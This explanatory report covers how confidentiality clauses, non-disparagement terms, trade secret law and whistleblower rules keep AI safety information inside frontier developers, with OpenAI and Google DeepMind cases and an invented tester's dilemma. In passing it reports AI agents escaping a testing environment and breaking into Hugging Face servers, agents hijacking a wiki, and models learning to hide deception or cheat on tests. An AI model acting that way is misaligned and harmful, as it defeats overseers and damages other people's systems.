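# Confidentiality clauses, trade secrets and the disclosure of AI safety information

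## What keeps safety information inside an AI company?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know things about those models that nobody else does. Before a release, their staff test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people using it, and whether its safeguards hold under attack. After release, they see how people misuse it and what goes wrong. They publish some of what they learn and give governments some of the rest. The term "safety information" means non-public facts relevant to whether an AI system could cause serious harm.

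Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, set out what safety information consists of. Some of it describes how a company builds and uses a model: the architecture, computing power, data and training methods. Some describes danger, such as safety test results, evidence that a model can deceive people or help with weapons, and accidents and near misses. The rest concerns protection, meaning the model's safeguards, the company's security and review procedures, and any failures to follow those procedures.

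### Four barriers

Four legal barriers keep safety information inside an AI company. They are easy to confuse because one employment contract can contain two of them and a single public statement can breach all four.

| Barrier | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause | Disclosing whatever the contract defines as confidential | People and firms that signed: staff, contractors, outside evaluators | The company, by dismissal or a lawsuit |
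| Non-disparagement clause | Criticising the company, even without revealing a secret | People who signed, sometimes for life | The company, by the same means or by withholding money |
| Trade secret law | Taking, using or disclosing a trade secret without permission | Anyone who knows, or should know, that the secret came from theft or a breach of confidence | The company in court; in the United States, federal prosecutors too |
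| Government secrecy | Disclosing classified or otherwise restricted official information | Chiefly officials and contractors with access to it | The government, by withdrawing access, by dismissal or by prosecution |

A confidentiality clause covers any information that falls within its wording, and the company need not show that the information is valuable. On paper, a loosely drafted clause can therefore cover trivial facts as well as a failed safety test. The clause binds only people who have signed it, so companies ask outside evaluators, who test a model but are not the developer's employees, to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract made solely to keep information confidential.

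A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, so a former employee who calls a company careless may be in breach without revealing any secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign such a clause (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind were protesting against a clause that banned criticism for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says that it does not hold former employees to the clause and that new recruits now sign a different contract. The protesting staff want the older contracts changed as well.

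Trade secret law applies even without a signed agreement. It protects information that has economic value because it is not generally known, provided the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection still applies after the information leaves the company, so a rival firm, or in principle a newspaper, can face a claim if it accepts a secret knowing that someone broke a promise of confidentiality by disclosing it.

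A company can waive a confidentiality clause or publish its own trade secrets, but it cannot release information that a government has classified, even when the information is about its own model. More safety information would be classified if governments took a larger part in building AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considered a government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual task a person can, and found it unclear how far existing law would protect a whistleblower inside it. One US rule does protect contractors' staff who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

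### Why companies want secrecy

Competition is an obvious reason for companies to keep safety information private. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) looked at models that companies use for their own research. They point out that rivals could learn about a new training run well before any release from figures on how a company divides its computing power. Rivals might also hurry if they learned that a company had shifted much of that power to internal research.

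Security is another reason companies keep safety information private. A description of a safeguard can help people get round it, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could use the description too. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's capabilities and risks "with care taken to minimize information hazards" (facts that do harm when they spread) and to protect commercially sensitive information.

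Companies also worry about lawsuits, and the more carefully they look for dangers, the more records they create that could be used against them in court. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that a review may help establish negligence if it shows that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly.

Legal protection for secrets may even lead to more sharing. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the legal scholar Mark Lemley's argument that a firm able to rely on the law to protect its software has less need for physical barriers such as encryption, and may show the software to more people. Similarly, a developer might not give an outside evaluator access without an NDA.

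Charnock and colleagues think that companies could manage most of the risks of disclosing safety information by publishing summaries and giving the detail to regulators, or to third parties under an NDA. They concede that this does not fully protect a company's reputation, because a worrying practice will concern a regulator however discreetly the company reports it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, adds that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. Avoiding embarrassment is the weakest reason for secrecy. It is also hard for outsiders to detect, because the company can usually cite competition or security instead.

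### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Outsiders can test a model that is on sale, but they cannot test one that the company has not released or read the results of its recent internal tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When assessors do get non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

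Outsiders sometimes discover safety problems that a company has not disclosed. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months and disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. The researchers could find evidence because the agents had acted on someone else's website, whereas a bad score on an internal test leaves no such evidence outside the company.

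US legislators also have to rely on AI companies to tell them what outside investigators were not shown. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. In September a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had denied the investigators any information they requested.

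In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They also wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Their description of companies' obligations is now somewhat out of date. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But Charnock and colleagues observe that the law does not specify what information about these internally used models a company should disclose or make public.

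Bommasani and colleagues cite the oil industry as a warning. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. The parallel is loose, because AI companies do publish unflattering results. Anthropic, for example, disclosed a large increase in the hacking abilities of its Mythos model before releasing it. Still, for years the oil companies' public statements did not match what they knew, and outsiders had no independent assessment of the internal research to compare with those statements.

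### Why the recipient matters

An insider with safety information can take it to a manager, the board, a regulator, a member of Congress, an outside evaluator or the press. A manager may be able to fix the problem without the information leaving the company, but may also be the person who caused it. A regulator can demand more documents and, where a statute allows, impose penalties. Congress can hold hearings and change the law; Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions on its own. An outside evaluator can judge whether a test result is as bad as it looks, but cannot order the company to act. A journalist can inform the public, but the information also reaches attackers and competitors and cannot be withdrawn.

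Kolt and colleagues base their reporting scheme on these differences. Companies would disclose details of training only to governments, but would disclose test results, incidents and safeguards to other developers and independent experts as well. They ask that government recipients be independent and able to keep the information secret, understand it and act on it. They also acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a technique for making a model safer is also a fact about how the company builds it.

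Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protection as a legal ban on retaliation against people, generally employees, who report wrongdoing in an organisation. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and lawsuits. The ban tends to apply only to reports on specified subjects made through specified channels, and many statutes also require the person to have reasonably believed what she reported. A report that meets these conditions is a protected disclosure. Some statutes also contain an override provision, which makes a contract term void or unenforceable to the extent that it blocks a protected disclosure.

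These protections give a dismissed employee a legal claim, but they do not make the information public or prevent the dismissal, and she must still answer whatever reason the employer gives for it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is true. The United States also has no single federal whistleblower law, and most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, so they do not cover reports of many dangers that no law yet forbids.

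The question of who may receive safety information became a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Wang's case instead concerned her access to an executive's email, which she says she had asked the IT department to remove. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on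 its own*, the three maintain that they stayed within the mandates of their jobs while the company was still writing its rules for the investigation. OpenAI has not said what information it believes they mishandled, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

The content of the disclosure may not have made much legal difference. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that existing law generally protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but does not protect those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law covering disclosure to an outside AI safety organisation, and thought there probably should not be one. If he is right, an employee could be protected for sending a test result to the state's attorney general but not for sending it to METR. Twenty House Democrats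 asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect the company's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but on Bullock's account the three might not legally count as whistleblowers.

### An invented example

Suppose that Ruth works on the testing team of a frontier developer. One of the team's tests measures how often a new model can break into a simulated company network without help, so a high score is bad news. The developer's published report gives a score of 12 per cent. Ruth knows that the model scored 35. She holds four items:

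- the true score
- the test prompts, which are the instructions the team gave the model
- a training detail that explains the result: the developer had trained the model on a large set of hacking exercises, prepared by a method its rivals do not know
- the email in which two executives settled which figure to publish

An ordinary employment contract would treat all four as confidential information, though they otherwise have little in common. A rival would learn nothing from the score about how to build a model, and customers and regulators could both use it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can publish general facts about a model's risks without weakening security, but should take care with specific vulnerabilities and warn whoever can fix them before publishing. The prompts need that kind of care because an attacker could reuse them and a developer could spoil the test by training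 a model on them. However, an outside evaluator cannot repeat the test without them.

A competitor would pay for the training detail, and Kolt and colleagues would share it only with governments. The email would not help a competitor or an attacker, but it could hurt the company more than the other three items because it may show whether the wrong figure was a mistake or deliberate.

If Ruth had signed a non-disparagement clause, she would breach it by telling a reporter that nobody should trust her employer's safety reports, even if she left all four in the office. If a government agency had run the test and classified the result, her employer could not release the score.

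## When is safety information a trade secret?

A company that wants to keep a test result private has good reason to call it a trade secret, because trade secret law can apply to people who never signed a contract. A court would decide whether the result qualifies by applying a three-part test that is much the same in American and European law.

### The three-part test

American companies can sue over trade secrets under federal or state law. The federal definition is in the United States Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021). Most state definitions follow the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law from 1979. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces the act with its drafters' comments. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gave member states a common definition. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey,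 2026) describes protection before the directive as "markedly uneven". A WIPO overview traces the directive's wording to TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

| Element | US federal law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means | People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it |
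| Value | The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because of that secrecy | The information has commercial value because it is secret |
| Protection | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps, in the circumstances, to keep it secret |

The federal definition of a trade secret can cover almost any kind of financial, business, scientific or technical information, whether or not anyone has written it down, so Ruth could disclose a trade secret by reciting it from memory. Someone who learned a trade secret under a duty of confidence breaks the law by disclosing it without permission, even if no rival uses it. Disclosure alone is enough because public knowledge can destroy a trade secret.

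Whether information is secret depends on whether people in the trade know it. Until 2016 the federal definition referred to what "the public" knew, but Congress changed it to refer to people who could profit from the information. The Uniform Act's comment gives the example of a method of casting metal that most people have never heard of but every foundry uses, which is not a trade secret. Likewise, if the safety teams at all the leading developers know that a certain kind of training makes models cheat on tests, none of those companies can claim that fact as a trade secret, even if it would surprise the public.

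The company has to prove this element. In July 2026 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, overturned a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had put the burden on the defendant. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the judge had told jurors that the defendant must prove that others could have discovered the claimed secrets lawfully. In criminal cases, however, prosecutors need not "prove a negative" by showing that nobody ever disclosed the secret, according to the commentary to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*.

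Reasonable protection is the easiest element to satisfy. The Uniform Act's comment gives as examples telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it and controlling entry to the plant. Companies need not take extreme or very expensive precautions, and they can share a secret with staff and licensees under controlled conditions. But a developer that gives an outside evaluator an unpublished result without an NDA risks losing its claim, so it may require one even for a result it would be willing to publish. The rule also encourages companies to label too much as secret, because they can easily make every employee promise to keep everything confidential.

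### Clear cases and disputed ones

A training recipe, meaning the data, methods and settings a developer used to build a model, meets the trade secret test most easily. Rivals would pay for it and usually cannot work it out from the finished model. Even so, a company may have to do more than assert its value. California requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, describing its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

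In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026), but saw a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later. The case concerns xAI's constitutional rights, so it may end without a ruling on what counts as a trade secret. Still, Bernal's order suggests that a company should be ready to explain how a particular disclosure would help a rival.

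Knowledge of what did not work can also be a trade secret. The drafters of the Uniform Act deliberately included it because a competitor would value the result of long and expensive research proving that a process "will not work". Suppose a developer spends months training a model not to deceive its users and finds that the model has only learned to hide its deception better. A competitor who knew this could skip the experiment and avoid releasing a model with the same fault. The finding's value to competitors makes the developer's legal claim strong, and it is also why other safety teams need the information.

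That claim becomes harder to enforce when the researcher who ran the experiment changes jobs, since she cannot forget the result. The directive's definition of a trade secret excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. Under Article 1, *Subject matter and scope*, the directive also gives no ground for limiting how employees use experience and skills they acquired honestly. Knowing that "this approach fails" could count as the company's secret or the researcher's experience, probably depending on how specific the knowledge is.

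Whether a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, is a trade secret depends partly on who found it. A user who discovers one by experimenting with a public chatbot has not stolen a trade secret under American law, which treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as proper means of acquiring information. The user may own a trade secret in the method if finding it took long and costly work. The EU Trade Secrets Directive also permits reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product but lets a contract forbid it, so the chatbot's terms of use may matter more than trade secret law. A developer's unpublished collection of jailbreaks has a better claim to protection, because other developers could use it to test their models. It keeps that value until the methods become widely known in the field.

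An incident report usually mixes protected and unprotected facts. The outside researchers who found traces of OpenAI's agents on the German wiki owed the company no duty to keep quiet about them. OpenAI's internal analysis of why the agents behaved that way may be protected, because it could reveal how the company trains and supervises agents, which rivals would like to know.

Whether a failed safety test is a trade secret is open to dispute. The company can argue that a failure is a negative result of the kind the Uniform Trade Secrets Act protects, but a competitor cannot learn from a bare score which method to avoid. The company has a stronger argument for tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score for hacking would reveal its progress to rivals, which may affect how fast they work and what they spend. The score becomes less valuable as a secret once the model is on sale and anyone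 can measure its abilities.

The hardest case is a fact whose secrecy benefits the company only by sparing it embarrassment, such as a record of an executive ignoring a warning. Read literally, the American definition would make almost any damaging fact a trade secret, because a rival could "obtain economic value" from its disclosure by quoting it to customers. A court could avoid that result by reading "independent economic value" to mean value in running a business, not the benefit of avoiding bad publicity.

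European companies can point to Recital 14 of the directive, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its binding articles. It treats information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's "business or financial interests", and a scandal harms both. But the recital also requires a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality. A company could have such an interest in keeping an unfinished investigation quiet, but would have much more difficulty showing one in concealing a completed investigation from customers who are relying on the product.

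### Naming the secret

An inventor who wants a patent must publish a description of the invention, so others can read what the law forbids them to copy, but there is no public register of trade secrets. A company can tell a departing employee that she knows its trade secrets without saying which of the things she knows are secret, and if it sues, it may not have to identify them precisely at first.

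California's trade secret statute requires a claimant to identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* that this rule does not apply to claims made only under the federal act. The trial judge had struck out secrets that Quintara had not described specifically enough. Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Issues Important Decision Concerning Identification of Trade Secrets* (2025) reports that the appeals court found this to be an abuse of discretion. IPWatchdog's *Beyond State Law* (2025) explains that a federal claimant must still describe its secrets with "sufficient particularity" to separate them from general knowledge in the trade. But it need not do so "from the start", according to the court's opinion as quoted in White & Case's *Ninth Circuit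 relaxes standard for pleading federal trade secrets claims in California*.

There are good reasons for the delay. A company that suspects theft may not know exactly what was taken until it sees the defendant's files, and a careless description in a court document could spread the secret further. The directive recognises the related problem that fear of losing confidentiality in court often stops companies with real secrets from suing. But the delay also lets a company begin with a vague claim and refine it after seeing what the defendant has. The court called the timing a "delicate problem". Skadden's *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (2025) points out that judges can still manage when and how claimants disclose their secrets, which may help defendants.

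Companies can also claim a combination of facts as a trade secret, even if each fact is public. Under the directive, the test is whether people in the field know the information in its "precise configuration", and the Ninth Circuit's model instruction also allows combinations to qualify. A developer might therefore claim a test suite as a trade secret because of how it selected and arranged published attack methods. An employee who recognised every method from the research literature could reasonably think the suite contained nothing secret.

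More litigation may eventually clarify what counts as a trade secret. Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are turning to trade secret suits against competitors and former staff, partly because other intellectual property law protects AI poorly. But a case can end before a judge has to decide whether anything was secret. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's claim in June 2026 that OpenAI had poached its employees and encouraged them to steal source code. She held that asking a new recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not depend on whether the code was a trade secret.

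### Wider definitions in contracts

Most employees never need to apply the statutory test, because their contracts define confidential information much more broadly. Employment agreements at American technology companies often cover any non-public information that relates to the company's actual or planned business, research or development. Trade secrets usually appear in the list of examples that follows, alongside items such as customer lists, budgets and personnel matters.

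This formula drops the requirement of value. The directive excludes "trivial information" from trade secret protection, but under the contract the date of an office move is confidential until someone announces it. The formula can also cover information that an industry knows but the public does not. The foundry method in the Uniform Act's example is not a trade secret, because the whole industry knows it, but a clause covering everything non-public could still forbid a foundry worker to describe it to a newspaper. The same is true of a flaw that every AI developer has seen in its own models.

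Companies can reasonably argue for broad clauses because they cannot list in advance what their researchers will discover, and an employee deciding for herself whether a fact has economic value might get it wrong. A broad clause gives her a simple rule and helps the company show that it took reasonable measures to protect its real trade secrets. However, it also restricts a warning about a dangerous model in the same way as a leak of the model's code. An employee who sees both on one list, under a heading that mentions trade secrets, may assume that the law forbids her to disclose either.

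### Can evidence of wrongdoing be a trade secret?

Some critics of corporate secrecy would exclude evidence of wrongdoing from the definition of a trade secret. One argument is that a court protecting a concealed fraud would be working against the purpose of the law, since the Uniform Act's comment names "the maintenance of standards of commercial ethics" as one of the policies behind it. A second is that a secret fraud is valuable because the victims and the police do not know about it, not because competitors lack it, as with a secret recipe. In Europe, the directive also refers to a legitimate interest in secrecy, which a company concealing a crime would struggle to show.

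The main reply is that lawmakers seem to have assumed that information about wrongdoing can be a trade secret. Recital 20 of the directive withholds protection where "disclosure of a trade secret" serves the public interest by revealing wrongdoing, which would be odd wording if such information could never be a trade secret. In 2016 Congress likewise gave people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity would have little use if trade secrets never contained evidence of violations.

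Documents also tend to contain both kinds of information. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests than on the road. The deceptive code was part of the software that ran the engine, and competitors could have learned legitimate engineering from that software. Under a rule that wrongdoing is never secret, an employee still would not know whether she could publish the whole program or only the part that detects a test.

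The reply is the more persuasive reading of the definition. The critics' points about ethics and legitimate interests are better reasons to allow some disclosures of trade secrets than to deny that the secrets exist. An employee's position depends on which approach a court takes. If evidence of wrongdoing is not a trade secret, trade secret law does not stop her from giving it to anyone, including a newspaper. If it is a trade secret subject to an exception, she must meet the exception's conditions, which in American law restrict whom she can tell.

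Even if the critics' view were fully accepted, the legal status of much safety information would not change. A model that can break into a computer network may be dangerous without its developer having done anything wrong. The developer's conduct becomes relevant if it lies about this capability or ignores a legal duty to report it.

### Katyal's case for whistleblowers

Companies can also benefit from trade secret claims that nobody tests. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Berkeley law professor Sonia Katyal, describes how this happens. The article dates from around 2019 but appeared in an online research archive only in 2026. It covers discrimination by algorithms, mainly those of private companies, with examples ranging from advertising and hiring to the criminal courts. AI safety researchers now face a similar legal problem.

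Katyal argues that companies came to rely on trade secrecy to protect algorithms because they lacked alternatives. Supreme Court decisions in 2010 and 2014 made software patents hard to obtain, and copyright protects the exact text of a program but not the method behind it. Nobody can tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, but examining it could end the secrecy. Most companies just assert that their code is a trade secret, and outsiders have no way to check.

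Earlier disputes over software show what can happen when companies keep their code secret. In 2005 the voting machine company Diebold refused to deposit its source code with an agent approved by North Carolina's election board, as state law required, and eventually withdrew from the state. In New Jersey, the maker of a breathalyser used to produce evidence against defendants kept its code private until a court ordered disclosure. Reviewers found that the program's detection of catastrophic errors had been switched off, so it could appear to work while running invalid code. They also found that the program consisted mainly of general algorithms that arguably were not trade secrets.

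Katyal does not think publishing code would solve the problem. A machine learning system's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code, and some systems are too complex for anyone to understand by reading them. Full disclosure could also help people manipulate a system. She turns to whistleblowers because insiders can see the data, the code and the effects together, and can take a specific concern to someone who will keep it confidential. The 2016 immunity appeals to her because it allows an official to examine a secret without making it public.

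Katyal supports the idea with figures on corporate fraud, where tips from employees first exposed nearly 40 per cent of cases, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits and 13.4 per cent for management reviews. The comparison with AI is imperfect. Fraud is illegal, and an employee who finds false accounts usually knows that something is wrong. A safety researcher looking at an ambiguous test result may not know whether it is dangerous, let alone whether it breaks a law. Katyal accepts that employees will often face this uncertainty.

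Katyal also takes the companies' objections seriously. An employee with a grievance might search confidential files for something to report, and she quotes a court's remark that whistleblowing policy does not authorise staff to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of documents. Companies might respond by showing their algorithms only to their most loyal employees. In an AI company, the people most likely to object to a risky decision might then be the first to lose access to the test results. Bommasani and colleagues think clear reporting procedures can reduce the conflict by helping concerns reach the right people while limiting the exposure of trade secrets.

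### Classifying Ruth's four items

Ruth's contract makes all four of her items confidential, but her employer would have a much better chance of proving trade secret status for some than for others.

The training detail is the clearest case. If Ruth's employer limits access to it, it meets every part of the trade secret test in both the United States and the European Union.

The test prompts probably qualify as trade secrets too, if the team wrote them and kept them private. Another developer could use them to evaluate its own models or to train a model to pass the test. The claim would be weaker if the team had copied most of them from a public collection, but the company could still argue that its selection was secret.

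Lawyers could argue either way about whether the true score is a trade secret. The employer would say that 35 per cent shows rivals how capable its model is, and a European court might consider the financial harm that disclosure would cause. Ruth's lawyer would answer that the number does not reveal how to build anything. If the model is already on sale, the lawyer could add that outsiders could get a similar result by running similar tests. The false figure of 12 per cent in the published report makes it harder for the employer to claim a legitimate interest in hiding the real one.

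The email has the weakest claim to trade secret protection. The company benefits from keeping it secret mainly because customers, regulators and courts then don't learn how two executives chose the published figure. If one of the executives also explained in the email how the hacking exercises had raised the score, the company could ask a judge to protect that passage and leave the rest open.

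## What do AI companies' contracts with staff and outside testers forbid?

AI companies rarely publish the contracts their staff sign. The public knows most about OpenAI's, because in May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained the papers the company gave to departing staff.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, as units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Equity "vests" once an employee has earned it, and employees normally expect to keep vested equity when they leave. But under OpenAI's separation letter, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox, departing employees were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units.

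A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, so an employee who read about this condition when she joined had little reason to worry. The document she received on leaving also required her never to criticise OpenAI, not to lure away its staff or interfere with its business, and to take any dispute to private arbitration. The agreement was confidential. Willison (2024) quotes Piper's first report, which said that a former employee would break the agreement even by acknowledging that it existed.

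The secrecy of these terms helps explain why they lasted so long. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. According to *OpenAI: Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024), everyone who left had signed until Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and those who had signed could not talk about it. Kokotajlo had not agreed to secrecy, so he could describe what the company had asked of him.

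Departing employees also had little time to decide. Some got seven days, although OpenAI had promised 60 in earlier documents. Business Insider reported that the company pushed back when at least two people asked for more time. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI always granted an extension in the end, but that its lawyer discouraged one departing employee from consulting an attorney.

OpenAI's equity units did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could sell them only in tender offers, which the company organised. Mowshowitz writes that when departing staff objected to the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI threatened to exclude them from these sales instead. It also claimed a right to buy units back at "fair market value", which it officially put at zero.

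A lawyer who drafts such agreements told Mowshowitz that much of this was standard practice. The lawyer thought anyone who receives equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, and anyone who signs without legal advice has accepted the risk. Companies have ordinary reasons for these terms. A release protects them from lawsuits by former employees, and a company may have to reveal confidential facts to answer a former employee's criticism. But the lawyer did not think a "release of claims" could fairly become a lifelong ban on criticism, and called the seven-day deadline highly unusual. Companies also usually give departing employees something new, such as severance pay, in return for their silence, whereas OpenAI was offering equity they had already earned.

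OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his admission that "it should never have been something we had in any documents". The documents make it harder to believe that he didn't know. Altman had signed the incorporation papers that allowed the company to take equity back, and Kwon had signed the separation letter. An executive can sign a long document without reading every term, but Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI said it noticed the problem in February 2024, yet it was still issuing papers with similar language on 29 April.

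Within days of Piper's reports, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the bans on criticism and on soliciting staff. It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Such agreements probably cover senior people who had the power to negotiate and who may know more than most. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was releasing a majority of its former staff.

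Mowshowitz doubted that the letter bound the company, since the recipients had given nothing in return and its author may not have had authority to make the promise. The letter also did not mention tender offers. One former employee stayed silent even after being released, because the agreement's secrecy term still seemed to apply. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, this person describes asking the personnel department for permission to say that the clause had existed. OpenAI agreed, but other former employees may not have thought to ask.

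The revelations had consequences beyond OpenAI's own contracts. The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June, though Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that it gave few details. In July, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Some people in the field also began to post "canaries" on their websites. A canary is a dated statement that its author has signed no agreement she is forbidden to mention. If she later signs one, she deletes the statement, which lets readers infer that she has signed.

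### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind's employment contract forbade staff to criticise the company, so they accepted the ban when they joined. The dispute over the ban began after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military work and its cloud computing contract with Israel. She criticised the company in public despite the ban. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that two researchers had resigned over military work that month, and that their British colleagues then checked their own contracts.

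The Washington Post made the protest public on 3 November, after its reporters read one contract and interviewed two current employees. The ban continued after employment, with no end date. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many staff had accepted it as a condition of getting the job. Dozens had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it with George Orwell's *1984*.

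A Google executive told the company's British staff that Google would not enforce its ban on public criticism of the company against people who had left (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). The new contract for recruits drops only the part of the ban that applies after they leave, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web (2026, *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*). Current staff may not criticise the company in public, whichever version they signed.

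The protesting staff want the older contracts changed too because an executive's assurance leaves them unsure what they may say, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Later managers could take a different view. If Google sued a former employee, she could ask an English court to hold the company to that assurance, but she would already be paying for a defence. One of the workers told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

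Liguori's account supports the point about intimidation. She told Breese that she had been prepared to lose her job, but that being sued by Google, whose parent company is worth about $3.5 trillion, was "different". Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) reproduces a post in which the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and the use of AI in warfare because of their contracts. Neither account shows how many people would have spoken without the clause. Still, a company that does not intend to use a term loses little by deleting it, and Google has not publicly explained why it keeps the old wording.

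There is a case for some limit on criticism by staff. Google says in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* that it has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and it provides internal channels for concerns. Colleagues may speak more freely in those channels if they trust each other not to take the argument to the press. Spider's Web adds that employees who criticise their employer are not automatically impartial, and may misjudge a risk or lack some of the context. These reasons support restraint during employment more strongly than they support a lifelong ban.

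Some reports called the disputed term an NDA, which makes the staff's demand sound broader than it is. Even if Google deleted the term from every contract, confidentiality clauses would still stop former employees from publishing test results.

### What other companies have promised

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the online forum LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and that some had been unclear about whether the signer could mention the clause. He said that the company was removing the clauses from its standard agreements, that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

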